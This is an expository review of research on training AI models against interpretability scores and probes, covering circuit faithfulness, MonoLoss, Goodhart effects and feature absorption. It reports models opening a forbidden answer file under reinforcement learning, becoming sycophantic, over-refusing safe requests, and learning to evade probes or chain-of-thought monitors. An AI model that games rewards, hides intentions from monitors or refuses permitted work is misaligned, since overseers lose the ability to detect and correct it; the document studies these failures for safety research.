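For any single network, stricter standards of faithfulness can't make the smallest acceptable circuit smaller. Let $k_{\text{ordinary}}$ be the size of the smallest circuit that stays within a given loss when researchers ablate everything else, and $k_{\text{adversarial}}$ the size of the smallest one that stays within it whatever the adversary removes. Removing everything is one of the adversary's options, so

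$$k_{\text{ordinary}} \le k_{\text{adversarial}}$$

In this limited sense, the conflict is one of principle, because a method that minimizes size subject only to task loss will shrink the circuit as far below $k_{\text{adversarial}}$ as it can. Drori's results suggest that a stricter test can require much larger circuits. Matching a pronoun to a name took about 10 nodes with zero ablation and about 100 with mean ablation, and freezing layer normalization also made circuits much larger.

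But the inequality doesn't imply that networks with smaller circuits have less faithful ones. A weight-sparse network could have both a lower $k_{\text{ordinary}}$ and a lower $k_{\text{adversarial}}$ than a dense network. The single-weight results make this plausible, but the 16-fold figure doesn't establish it, because it compares only $k_{\text{ordinary}}$, and some of the difference could come from sparse networks having more convenient sets of nodes to remove. Drori proposes modifying the pruning to find faithful circuits, then checking whether those circuits are still smaller in sparse models.

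How researchers choose the nodes also affects how much the two properties conflict in practice. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) rewrite the weight matrices of an existing dense model as products of two sparse matrices. They then rank the resulting units by their estimated effect on the task and keep the top ones, rather than optimizing a circuit directly for task loss. They measure sufficiency and necessity on new examples, and repeat one evaluation with zero ablation because of Miller and colleagues' findings. Ranking gives less opportunity to exploit cancellation than searching over every possible set. Drori expects circuits from similar attribution methods to be more faithful for this reason, but says this needs checking.

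*Circuit Condensation* (2026) changes the model instead. It repeatedly removes the least important connections and trains a small add-on to reproduce the original model's outputs using the remaining connections. The resulting circuits are small enough to test every subset of their parts, and they predict the original model's failures better than circuits of the same size from an unmodified model. Successful predictions are good evidence about behaviour, but the add-on may have taught the model a new way to produce that behaviour.

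## The case for training on interpretability scores

Researchers who train on interpretability scores have a general argument for doing so, and since 2022 they have also collected evidence. Drori's result could be taken as a reason not to optimize any such score, because Drori pruned for small circuits and found some that the network doesn't use.

### What the training changes

Training on a score means adjusting numbers to improve that score. The numbers can belong to an explanation, a dictionary or the network itself, and the risk depends on which of these is being adjusted.

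Pruning changes only the explanation of a network, not the network itself, so the worst outcome is a false explanation. Anyone can expose it with further experiments on the same network, as Drori did.

Training a dictionary also leaves the network unchanged, but researchers use the dictionary's features in later explanations. If those features become cleaner because the dictionary drops the parts of the activations that are hard to interpret, every circuit built from the features will lack those parts too. Reconstruction error partly reveals this loss, and researchers can always train another dictionary on the same activations.

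Some methods change the network itself, including regularizers that reward it for being easy to explain and rewards computed from its activations. Changing the network carries the most risk, because it may learn to score well without becoming clearer, and a copy from before the training is a different network, so it can't serve as an untouched version for comparison. The potential gain is also largest here, because a network that really is simpler should be easier to explain by any method.

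### The argument from indifference

Ordinary training optimizes only a network's loss. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) of the interpretability company Goodfire argue that if two features reduce the loss equally, training doesn't favor either. Many networks can reach about the same loss and still differ greatly in how easy they are to understand, so mild additional training pressure toward interpretability could select a clearer one with little increase in loss.

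A short calculation makes this more exact. Let $R(\theta)$ be the loss of a network with parameters $\theta$, and let $\omega(\theta) \ge 0$ be a score for how unclear it is. Training minimizes $R + \lambda\omega$. Among the networks with the lowest possible loss $R_{\min}$, call the one with the best score $\theta_0$. If training finds the true minimum $\theta_\lambda$, then

$$R(\theta_\lambda) + \lambda\,\omega(\theta_\lambda) \le R_{\min} + \lambda\,\omega(\theta_0)$$

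Since $R(\theta_\lambda)$ can't be below $R_{\min}$, the chosen network scores at least as well as $\theta_0$ on interpretability. Its loss exceeds $R_{\min}$ by at most $\lambda\,\omega(\theta_0)$, which is small if $\lambda$ is small or if some network with loss $R_{\min}$ is very interpretable.

This guarantees only a good score. If an obscure network can also get a low $\omega$, training may produce that one instead of a clear one. Real training also rarely finds the true minimum, so experiments are needed to test whether clear, accurate networks exist and whether training can reach them.

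*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* gave early evidence that networks can be made more monosemantic without increasing their loss. The researchers trained small networks to recover 512 features compressed into 64 dimensions, with about eight features present at a time. Networks with 1,024 neurons reached the same loss at different learning rates but had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each.

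The researchers then steered training towards such solutions. They had noticed that monosemantic neurons have moderately negative biases. A bias is a constant added to a neuron's input, and a negative one keeps the neuron from firing unless the input is strong, which probably filters out interference. So they started all the biases near −1. No neuron fires at that point, so training has no gradient. To fix this, they slowly shrank the biases towards zero until neurons began to fire. They stopped the shrinking halfway through training so that it couldn't affect the final loss. The networks became highly monosemantic at every learning rate, with about the same loss as before.

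The monosemanticity score was not part of the loss, so training could not exploit it. The experiment therefore supports the premise that training neither favors nor penalizes interpretability, but it doesn't test what happens when researchers optimize such a score.

The toy networks were also a favourable case. With 256 to 512 neurons, the networks had none to spare, and the more monosemantic ones had slightly higher losses. When inputs contained about twice as many features as dimensions, almost no neurons were monosemantic. A language model that stores its features in superposition is closer to these cases than to a network with two neurons per feature.

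Timing may matter too. The researchers tentatively believe that no path of equal loss connects the monosemantic and polysemantic solutions. If so, a mild push toward the monosemantic solution could work early in training but fail once the network has settled into a polysemantic one.

### Searching for the best explanation

If a faithfulness score is a good measure of explanations, why not search for the explanation that maximizes it? Zhou and Shah (2022) tried this in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, using a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. Their explanations rank the words of a sentence by importance. For a sentence $x$ of $L$ words, let $x_{-l}$ be the sentence without its $l$ top-ranked words and $x_{+l}$ the sentence with only those words. If $f$ is the classifier's confidence in its original answer, two standard scores are

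$$\kappa = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\big[f(x) - f(x_{-l})\big], \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\big[f(x) - f(x_{+l})\big]$$

Comprehensiveness, $\kappa$, is high if deleting the top-ranked words quickly lowers the classifier's confidence. Sufficiency, $\sigma$, is low if those words alone quickly restore it. Zhou and Shah maximized $\kappa - \sigma$ by building each ranking one word at a time and keeping the 100 best partial rankings at every step. Their rankings scored 0.720, compared with 0.649 for LIME, the best of five existing methods.

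They then checked for a Goodhart effect with four scores that the search hadn't used.

| Score | Better | Searched ranking | Best existing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that flip when the top word goes | Higher | 25.0% | 26.4% |
| Share of words to delete before the answer flips | Lower | 25.2% | 28.1% |
| Correlation with the effect of deleting each word alone | Higher | 0.438 | 1.000 |
| Steady rise in confidence as words return | Higher | 0.423 | 0.521 |

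Occlusion scores best in the first and third rows. It ranks words by the effect of deleting each one alone, which makes it optimal on those scores by construction. On the last score, a random ranking got 0.599 and beat every method, so Zhou and Shah reasonably conclude that this score is flawed. The searched rankings perform fairly well.

However, all these scores are computed by deleting words and measuring the change in the prediction, so some agreement is expected. A more independent test used reviews with random labels and planted words that revealed the label. A classifier trained on these reviews has to rely on the planted words, so the right explanation is known. The searched rankings identified the planted words best, or tied for best, in three of six set-ups, and at least one existing method did better in the other three. Optimizing the score did no visible harm on this test, but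 the searched rankings' large lead on the target score mostly did not carry over.

This may have gone better than Drori's pruning partly because the search had less freedom. The average sentence has 19 words, which allows about $10^{17}$ rankings. Drori's search could choose from more than $10^{87}$ circuits of 30 nodes.

### MonoLoss

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues made their fast version of MonoScore into a training objective for dictionaries, which they call MonoLoss. For each batch of 2,048 images, they compute the MonoScore of every unit in the set $K$ of active units and subtract the average from 1:

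$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{base}} + \lambda\left(1 - \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k \in K} MS_k\right)$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{base}}$ is the dictionary's usual loss, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the push. The extra term lengthened training by only 4%.

They trained four types of dictionary, each with 8,192 features, on three image encoders: CLIP, SigLIP2 and a vision transformer (ViT) trained to classify images. They did this with and without MonoLoss for each of the twelve pairs of dictionary type and encoder. The table shows the change on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Purity is the share of the images activating a unit that belong to their most common class, averaged over units.

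| Encoder | Dictionary | Purity | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | BatchTopK | 0.144 → 0.462 | 0.846 → 0.840 |
| CLIP | TopK | 0.159 → 0.251 | 0.817 → 0.819 |
| CLIP | JumpReLU | 0.208 → 0.446 | 0.769 → 0.752 |
| CLIP | Basic | 0.002 → 0.007 | 0.779 → 0.741 |
| SigLIP2 | BatchTopK | 0.233 → 0.326 | 0.846 → 0.848 |
| SigLIP2 | TopK | 0.340 → 0.416 | 0.651 → 0.647 |
| SigLIP2 | JumpReLU | 0.249 → 0.337 | 0.779 → 0.779 |
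| SigLIP2 | Basic | 0.037 → 0.077 | 0.652 → 0.627 |
| ViT | BatchTopK | 0.152 → 0.723 | 0.787 → 0.763 |
| ViT | TopK | 0.128 → 0.431 | 0.809 → 0.811 |
| ViT | JumpReLU | 0.287 → 0.609 | 0.799 → 0.757 |
| ViT | Basic | 0.002 → 0.004 | 0.764 → 0.714 |

Purity rose in all twelve pairs, and MonoScore itself rose in eleven. Explained variance fell in eight pairs, by at most 0.05. That drop is modest in absolute terms, but in the last row it increased the unexplained share by about a fifth, from 0.236 to 0.286. Neither column measures whether the encoder would still work if the reconstruction replaced its own activations, so the lost variance could matter more or less than its size suggests.

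Individual units also look better. The unit that fired strongly on polar bears used to fire weakly on other things, including sports and food. After training with MonoLoss, it fires mostly on bears at every strength.

### Whether purity confirms the gain

Training on MonoScore should raise MonoScore, so the case for MonoLoss depends largely on purity. Purity is a partly independent check because it uses class labels, which MonoLoss doesn't. Dictionaries with the same MonoScore can also differ widely in purity. With MonoLoss, CLIP's TopK and basic dictionaries both have an average MonoScore of 0.550 on ImageNet, but their purities are 0.251 and 0.007.

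But both scores tend to rise when a unit stops firing on images outside its main group, and neither falls much if the unit also stops firing on most of that group. The ImageNet validation set has 50 images in each of 1,000 classes, so a unit that fires on $n$ images can't have a purity above $50/n$. A unit that fires on 500 images gets at most 0.1, even if it detects something as coherent as "dog". For the average purity to reach 0.723, at least 69% of the active units must fire on 500 or fewer of the 50,000 images.

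The rise in purity is good evidence that units became more selective in a way that fits human categories. They may now be good class detectors, but they may also have become too narrow, since purity doesn't count the images a unit misses. To tell which, we would need to measure the share of each class that its unit catches, or ablate the unit to see what it does.

### Fine-tuning with MonoLoss

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues also used MonoLoss to fine-tune two image classifiers, which changes the classifiers themselves. They reported that when they applied it directly, the network kept its MonoScore high by overfitting a fixed subset of images. This is a Goodhart effect. They suspected that the last layer was unsuitable because it hadn't originally been trained to have monosemantic units, so they added a linear layer before the classification head and applied MonoLoss to that layer's output.

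The extra layer may solve the overfitting, but it weakens the evidence about the network. The units that score well belong to a layer the original network didn't have, and the layers below could be as hard to understand as before.

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues also compared the units ranked tenth in the networks trained with and without MonoLoss. The baseline unit fired on 2,837 images and the MonoLoss unit on 73. The 73 images are alike, which they take as a sign that the unit now responds only to similar images. But a unit that had stopped recognizing most examples of its concept could also fire on a small set of similar images.

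The effect on accuracy was small. One classifier, ResNet-50, improved from 80.34% to 80.93% on ImageNet with the best of four values of $\lambda$, but did slightly worse than the baseline with the other three. This fits the argument from indifference better than the claim that MonoLoss improves accuracy.

### Rewards from a model's internal states

The largest experiments use probes, which are small classifiers, usually linear, that detect a concept such as "harmful" from a network's activations. Training against a probe raises the same problem as training on an interpretability score, because researchers optimize the network against the instrument they use to observe it, even though the probe's output doesn't measure how interpretable the network is. Goodfire used probes as rewards to reduce hallucinations in a language model, and reported in *Features as Rewards* that the probes still worked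 as monitors afterwards. Fel and colleagues extended the approach in November 2026.

One of their experiments tests the argument from indifference almost directly. They made a set of training photographs in which every waterbird appears over water and every landbird over land. The labels therefore can't show whether a classifier should use the bird or the background. An ordinary classifier was right on only 51.6% of its worst combination of bird and background. The researchers then penalized the output $s$ for depending on the direction $v$ that represents the background in the activations $z$. The simplest version of the penalty is

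$$\omega = \mathbb{E}\big[(\nabla s(z)\cdot v)^2\big]$$

Different versions raised worst-group accuracy to between 93% and 97.7%. Two solutions fitted the training data equally well, and the penalty steered training toward the intended one. This worked only because the researchers had estimated $v$ from 64 birds shown on both backgrounds, which gave them information that the labels lacked.

The main test with a language model used Qwen3.5-9B, which had to combine numbers to reach a target. The target was in a file the model had been told not to open, but the model could also work it out honestly because it was always the lowest number in a range given in the prompt. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the rate of opening the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. When the researchers subtracted a probe's score for forbidden file access from the reward, the model nearly stopped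 opening the file, and by the end it solved 96–98% of the problems honestly. Subtracting the score of a random direction didn't help, and discarding the runs that opened the file worked in only one of three attempts.

The effect carried over to chess puzzles with a forbidden answer file, a task the model hadn't trained on. The model opened the chess file 99% of the time after ordinary training on the number problems, but at most 0.4% of the time after training with the probe.

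### Checks for evasion

A model can lower a probe's score by behaving differently or by representing the same behaviour differently. If $\rho_\theta(\tau)$ is the probe's score on a text $\tau$ that the model $\pi_\theta$ wrote, the gradient of the average score has a part for each:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[\rho_\theta(\tau)] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\rho_\theta(\tau)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(\tau)\big]}_{\text{changes which texts it writes}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\rho_\theta(\tau)\big]}_{\text{changes the score of a given text}}$$

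Researchers can drop the second part by treating the score as a fixed number, like any other reward. In the file experiment, the original probe's accuracy fell from 98% to 57%, close to guessing, when training used both parts. It stayed between 87% and 90% when training used only the first. A new linear probe reached 97–98% in every case, so the information had moved but was still present.

Fel and colleagues recommend checking in stages: reuse the old probe, train a new linear one, train a nonlinear one, look at another layer, and finally have a separate model judge the output. The later stages are sometimes necessary. When they applied LEACE, an existing method for erasing a concept, to a middle layer of the bird classifier, linear probes could barely detect the background. But a nonlinear probe still detected it almost perfectly, and linear probes could detect it again within two layers.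 The information about the background had only changed form, and later layers could still use it.

Fel and colleagues tested language models of up to 32 billion parameters. Without the penalty, training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers made the 7, 13 and 32 billion parameter models more sycophantic. One version of the penalty prevented this and kept most of the training's benefits. For the smallest model, most pairs had a preferred answer from a strong model and a rejected answer from a weak one. In that model, the original probe got slightly worse at detecting sycophancy, and a new linear probe detected it perfectly. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that frontier systems are about 300 times the size of the models Goodfire tested. Fel and colleagues say it remains open whether their mostly favourable monitoring results will hold at the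 scale of frontier systems.

Longer training may be a problem even for small models. In another experiment, the reward consisted of an internal harmfulness score and a term that kept the model close to a teacher. The researchers computed the score on a frozen copy of the original model, so the trained model couldn't lower it by changing its own activations. Harmfulness on a standard set of requests fell from about 0.70 to 0.01, and the original probe stayed nearly as accurate. But the models also refused 14–20% of safe requests, up from 2% before training. When training continued, the answers turned into long moralizing passages or repeated refusals, which still received low harmfulness scores.

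## The case against training on interpretability scores

When Fel and colleagues trained their models for longer, the answers became useless but still scored excellently. Opponents of training on such scores expect this to happen whenever researchers optimize hard against a measurement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the best-known statement of their argument in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022). He considers training an AI against a detector of unaligned thoughts, which rewards the AI for having fewer such thoughts but also for having ones that are harder to detect. He concludes that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

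The argument also applies to scores for clarity. A network can improve such a score either by becoming clearer or by becoming obscure in a way the score doesn't measure. Which of these happens depends partly on how much worse the network does at its task when it becomes clearer. The argument from indifference assumes that this difference is very small. But a layer with more features than neurons needs superposition to represent them all, so its ordinary loss rewards something that a monosemanticity score penalizes. The easiest solution may then be to keep the superposition in a form the score misses. Fel and colleagues' main experiments were favourable in this respect, because neither the bird classifier nor the language model had to do worse at its task to satisfy the penalty.

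### Keeping some measurements out of training

A related norm is to keep some measurements out of training altogether. The most established example is a model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before answering. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) notes that this reasoning, like a model's activations, may contain things that training rewards the model for not showing in its outputs, such as an intention to misbehave. The reasoning can still contain them because reinforcement learning usually rewards the output and shapes the reasoning only indirectly. Models trained against monitors have sometimes learned to satisfy the monitor without changing the behaviour it was meant to detect.

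OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines say automated graders, which score a model's work during training, should not be able to see the chain of thought.

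A measurement can become less informative even if it is never used in training. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over its chain of thought, and that better base models can do more reasoning without writing it down. The researchers expect chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models scale, though they call both of their measures imperfect proxies.

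The norm also has a drawback, because researchers can't use a withheld measurement to train away the problems it reveals. But it still lets researchers train on one interpretability score if they withhold the others. Whether that is safe depends on how scores fail when researchers optimize them.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant (2018) distinguished four ways in which optimizing a proxy can weaken the proxy's link to the target. The examples here apply these distinctions to interpretability.

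| Kind | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | High scores are partly luck or error | The best of 200 dictionaries on a noisy description test is probably not as good as its score |
| Extremal | The link breaks down at extreme values | Lowering L0 may make features clearer, but at an L0 of 1 a huge dictionary can give every activation vector its own feature |
| Causal | The proxy and target are correlated, but changing the proxy doesn't change the target | Clear features have short descriptions, but making the descriptions shorter doesn't make the features clearer |
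| Adversarial | Something gains by scoring well without meeting the target | A network that gets reward for cheating can represent it in a way that a probe misses |

A correlation can also turn out to be causal, as *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* found for negative biases and monosemantic neurons.

Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial form of Goodhart's law involves an agent with its own goals. A network in training may have no goals, but it can be in a similar position if cheating increases its reward and a probe penalizes only the cheating it detects.

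### How much of a gain is real

The regressional kind is the easiest to calculate. Let $G$ be the property that researchers care about, such as how monosemantic a dictionary really is, and let $M$ be the score:

$$M = G + \xi$$

The error $\xi$ includes both random noise and systematic flaws in the score. Suppose that the true value $G$ and the error $\xi$ are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and equal variance. If a dictionary scores 4, its expected true value is 2, because the two terms have the same distribution and therefore contribute equally to the score on average.

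If the variances differ, the real share is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[G \mid M = m]}{m} = \frac{\text{Var}(G)}{\text{Var}(G) + \text{Var}(\xi)} = \rho^2$$

where $\rho$ is the ordinary correlation between the score and the target. If the correlation is 0.9, 81% of the gain is real, and if it is 0.5, only 25% is.

Repeating the test would reveal a random error, because the dictionary that scored 4 would score about 2 the next time. But if the error comes from a flaw in the score, such as a tendency to rise when a unit fires on fewer images, the dictionary would score 4 again.

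In this model, choosing dictionaries with higher scores always raises their average true value. If $G$ and $\xi$ both have a variance of 1, the top 1% of dictionaries by score have an average true value of 1.9, and the top one in a million have an average of 3.5. But the score becomes worse at ranking the dictionaries that remain. Its correlation with the true value is 0.71 overall, 0.30 within the top 1% and 0.19 within the top one in a million. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that for normal variables this correlation approaches zero as selection becomes stricter, but extremely slowly.

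### Errors with heavier tails

The results are worse if large errors are more common than in a normal distribution. To score at least $m$, a clear dictionary with a true value of 1 needs an error of at least $m - 1$, while an obscure one with a true value of 0 needs an error of at least $m$. The table shows how many times more likely the clear dictionary is to reach a given score.

| Distribution of the error | Score of 2 | Score of 4 | Score of 6 |
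|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 7 | 43 | 291 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Power law, chance of exceeding $x$ proportional to $x^{-2.5}$ | 5.7 | 2.1 | 1.6 |

If scoring errors are normally distributed, higher scores are increasingly good evidence that a dictionary is clear. If the errors are exponential, higher scores are no better or worse as evidence, because raising the required score by a point reduces a clear dictionary's chance of reaching it by the same factor as an unclear one's. If the errors follow a power law, very high scores are weak evidence, because large errors are common enough that a point of real clarity hardly affects a dictionary's chance of reaching such a score.

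El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyzed a target spread evenly between 0 and 1, which averages 0.5 without selection. With exponential errors, the average true value rises until the required score reaches 1, then stays constant. Their formula gives a plateau of 0.90 if the average error is 0.1 and 0.58 if it is 1. They call this a weak Goodhart effect because stricter selection stops helping but does no harm. With power-law errors, the average true value rises and then falls back towards 0.5, which they call a strong Goodhart effect.

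They also suggest, as a rule of thumb, that one shouldn't select more strictly than the top 14% when the correlation between score and target is 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The correlations between interpretability scores and human judgements in the previous sections are all much lower.

But the rule doesn't apply to every distribution. When the target also follows a power law, the harm can start much later. In one example that El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot, it started at around the top one in four million, even though the error had a much heavier tail than the target. If the target has the heavier tail, the score becomes an excellent guide among the top candidates. The outcome therefore depends on how the error's tail compares with the target's, and nobody seems to have measured this for interpretability scores.

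### When the error depends on the target

These results assume that the error is independent of the target. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops this assumption and defines four outcomes by what happens as the required score rises.

| Outcome | What happens |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The score stays correlated with the target, which approaches its maximum |
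| Benign | The correlation falls to zero, but the target still approaches its maximum |
| Weak | The target's average stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The target's average approaches its minimum |

The 2025 definitions differ slightly from El-Mhamdi and Hoang's earlier ones. When power-law errors bring the target back to its ordinary average, the effect is strong under the earlier definitions but weak under the 2025 ones, because the average isn't the target's minimum.

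Majka and El-Mhamdi show that if the target and error are jointly normal and the target varies more, the outcome is benign even if the two are correlated. For a score threshold $m$, the average true value is approximately

$$\frac{\text{Var}(G) + \text{Cov}(G,\xi)}{\text{Var}(G) + \text{Var}(\xi) + 2\,\text{Cov}(G,\xi)}\;m$$

The numerator is also the covariance between the score and the target. So if the variables are jointly normal and the score is positively correlated with the target, selecting on the score never becomes harmful, however strict the selection is.

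The result is much worse in their other case, where the target has an exponential distribution and the error has a heavy tail and tends to be largest where the target is smallest. As the required score $m$ rises, the average true value falls towards zero in proportion to $1/m^{b-1}$, where a larger $b$ means that the error has a lighter tail. With $b = 3$, raising the required score tenfold lowers the average true value about a hundredfold. A lighter tail causes a *faster* decline here, so the weight of the tail isn't enough to predict the harm.

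Interpretability scores can have errors of this kind. The huge dictionary with an L0 of 1 has a very large error in its score and a very low true value.

However, these constructed examples show that optimization can be harmful, but not how often it is. Many interpretability scores also have a maximum. Purity and MonoScore, for example, can't exceed 1. If the target is also between 0 and 1, the error can't exceed 1 either, so the results about extreme errors don't apply directly. A bounded score can still fail, as MonoScore does for a unit that fires on only two near-identical photographs. For bounded scores, the important question is how many of the units or networks with near-perfect scores are actually clear.

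### When gradient descent applies the pressure

El-Mhamdi and Hoang model optimization as selection, where researchers draw candidates from a fixed distribution and keep those with the highest scores. This is a good model of choosing the best of several finished training runs, but not of training itself. The equation $M = G + \xi$ still holds during training, because it defines the error $\xi$. But the target $G$ and the error are unlikely to be independent, as the model assumes, because both depend on the same weights. Training also produces networks that random sampling would almost never find, so the candidates don't come from a fixed distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say it is unclear which distribution best describes a model's parameters after optimization.

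For gradient descent, what matters first is how easily training can change the target and the error. A small step of size $s$ in the direction that most improves the score changes the target by about

$$\Delta G \approx s\left(\|\nabla G\|^2 + \nabla G \cdot \nabla \xi\right)$$

where $\nabla G$ and $\nabla \xi$ are the gradients of the target and the error with respect to the weights. If these gradients are perpendicular, the real share of the gain is

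$$\frac{\|\nabla G\|^2}{\|\nabla G\|^2 + \|\nabla \xi\|^2}$$

This has the same form as the share under selection, but with squared gradients instead of variances. If the error's gradient is three times as large as the target's, only a tenth of the score's gain is improvement in the target. This can happen even when the score correlates almost perfectly with the target across existing networks. If the two gradients point in sufficiently opposite directions, the target gets worse from the first step.

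A score's strong correlation with interpretability across existing dictionaries is weak evidence that the score is safe to train on. Researchers would also need to know whether making a network clearer takes a smaller change in its weights than exploiting the score does.

Optimization can also do harm without heavy tails. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) used small simulated environments, such as grids in which an agent moves towards a goal. They mixed the true reward with another random reward in varying proportions to create proxies that ranged from nearly correct to useless. As they optimized each proxy more strongly, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

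The rewards in these environments have a limited range, so extreme errors weren't the cause. Karwowski and colleagues explain the result geometrically. They represent the agent's possible policies as a shape with flat sides, and each reward is highest at one of its corners. Optimizing a proxy may at first bring the agent closer to the corner where the true reward is highest, but if the proxy differs enough from the true reward, further optimization takes the agent to a different corner. The 19.3% figure depends on their mix of proxies and environments, so it isn't an estimate for interpretability scores. They also computed the policies exactly instead of training a neural network.

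### Mild pressure and independent checks

Supporters of training on interpretability scores can accept all of this and reply that they only need to train within the range where the score still helps. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's exponential and power-law examples, the target improves before it levels off or declines. Researchers could apply mild pressure, check the results with measurements they didn't train on, and stop when these no longer improve. Karwowski and colleagues propose an early-stopping rule that provably avoids the decline in their setting. But any such guarantee has to assume something about how far the proxy is from the target, because training on a proxy that was the target's exact opposite would do harm immediately.

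An accident at OpenAI gives this reply some support. Automated graders could see the chain of thought during some of the reinforcement learning for recent models. OpenAI says in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that its evidence makes it less concerned about these particular incidents. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with the analysis. But OpenAI still expects chains of thought to become harder to monitor under enough pressure, and it aims not to grade them. The incidents suggest that limited exposure doesn't always do obvious damage, but they don't show how much exposure would be safe.

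Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, object that nobody can know in advance when further optimization becomes harmful. They conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimization, because passing that point could lead to an irreversible loss of control. The objection is good if researchers get only one attempt, but much weaker for a dictionary, which they can test and retrain. They don't need to know where the harmful range starts if they can reliably detect when they have entered it.

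Reliable detection requires a score whose errors differ from those of the training score. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several proxies. If four scores have independent errors, each with the same variance as the target, the real share of a high average score is $1/(1 + \frac{1}{4}) = 80\%$, compared with 50% for a single score. But averaging doesn't remove errors the scores share. Adding purity to MonoScore would help less than this calculation suggests, because both give higher scores to narrow units.

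Researchers also have to avoid optimizing the withheld measurement by accident. Suppose they train 20 dictionaries on one score and keep the one that does best on another. If the withheld score's error is normal and has the same variance as the target, the winner will score 2.6 on average, but its expected true value will be only 1.3. To estimate the winner's true value, they would need a third measurement that they hadn't used to choose it.

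The most informative experiment would train otherwise identical networks with different amounts of pressure to raise an interpretability score. It would then plot a causal measure not used in training, such as how well people's explanations predict the effects of ablations, against that score. If both rise together, the pressure is still useful. If the score keeps rising while the causal measure levels off, more pressure is useless, and if the causal measure falls, more pressure is harmful. The experiment should include layers with fewer neurons than features, where the incentive to exploit the score is strongest.

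## How sparsity penalties hide complexity in dictionaries and transcoders

Dictionaries and transcoders make it easier to see how optimizing a score can go wrong, because training them leaves the network unchanged. Researchers can build small examples whose true features or mechanism they know, then check whether the best-scoring explanation matches them. Often it doesn't, and in several of these examples the sparsity penalty favours a wrong explanation over a correct one that reconstructs the activations equally well.

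### Feature absorption

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) showed that sparse autoencoders handle pairs of properties badly when one implies the other. For example, if a word is "short", it always starts with S.

Suppose a network represents "starts with S" as a direction $f_1$ and "is the word 'short'" as a perpendicular direction $f_2$, both of length 1. Its activation vector is $f_1 + f_2$ on "short" and $f_1$ on other S words. The obvious dictionary has one feature for each direction, but a different one produces exactly the same reconstructions.

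| | Obvious dictionary | Absorbing dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| On "sun" | The S feature writes $f_1$ | The S feature writes $f_1$ |
| On "short" | The S feature writes $f_1$ and the "short" feature writes $f_2$ | The "short" feature writes $f_1 + f_2$ |
| Features active on "short" | 2 | 1 |

Both dictionaries have zero reconstruction error, but the absorbing dictionary has a lower sparsity penalty, so its total loss is lower. Its S feature has an exception that neither the reconstruction error nor the sparsity penalty measures.

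Training can get there gradually. Let $\delta$ measure how far absorption has gone, from 0 to 1. On "short", the S feature fires at strength $1-\delta$, and the "short" feature fires at strength 1 and writes $f_2 + \delta f_1$. The reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

whatever $\delta$ is. If a fraction $p$ of inputs are "short" and a fraction $q$ are other S words, the average sparsity penalty is proportional to $p(2-\delta) + q$. This falls steadily as $\delta$ rises, so gradient descent has no barrier to cross. The score improves from the first step while the S feature gets worse.

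The proof assumes perpendicular directions and covers only one family of dictionaries. It also lets the "short" feature's direction become longer than 1, which many training methods forbid. If every direction must have length 1, the "short" feature must fire at $\sqrt{2}$ instead, so full absorption lowers the total strength from 2 to about 1.41, which leaves a weaker incentive to absorb. TopK dictionaries have no sparsity penalty, but they allow a fixed number of active features per input, and absorption frees one of those places. *C²R* (2026) proves for a simple two-feature case that training with a sparsity penalty and training with TopK both favour absorption when reconstruction is equal.

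Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect by training dictionaries on four invented features. The dictionary recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one occurred only alongside another, the dictionary absorbed the more general one. The effect was milder when the specific feature occurred with the general one 95% of the time. The general one still fired when both were present, but at 0.67 instead of 1.

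They also found absorption in real language models. One public dictionary for Gemma-2-2B has a feature that seems to fire on tokens starting with S, but it doesn't fire on "short", where a feature for that word fires instead. The "short" feature's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction found by a linear probe, about a fifth of the S feature's similarity. But the "short" feature fires about five times as strongly as the S feature normally does, so it contributes about as much of the probe's direction. When the model had to name the word's first letter, ablating the "short" feature had a far larger effect than ablating any other feature. The effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the feature's component along the probe's direction.

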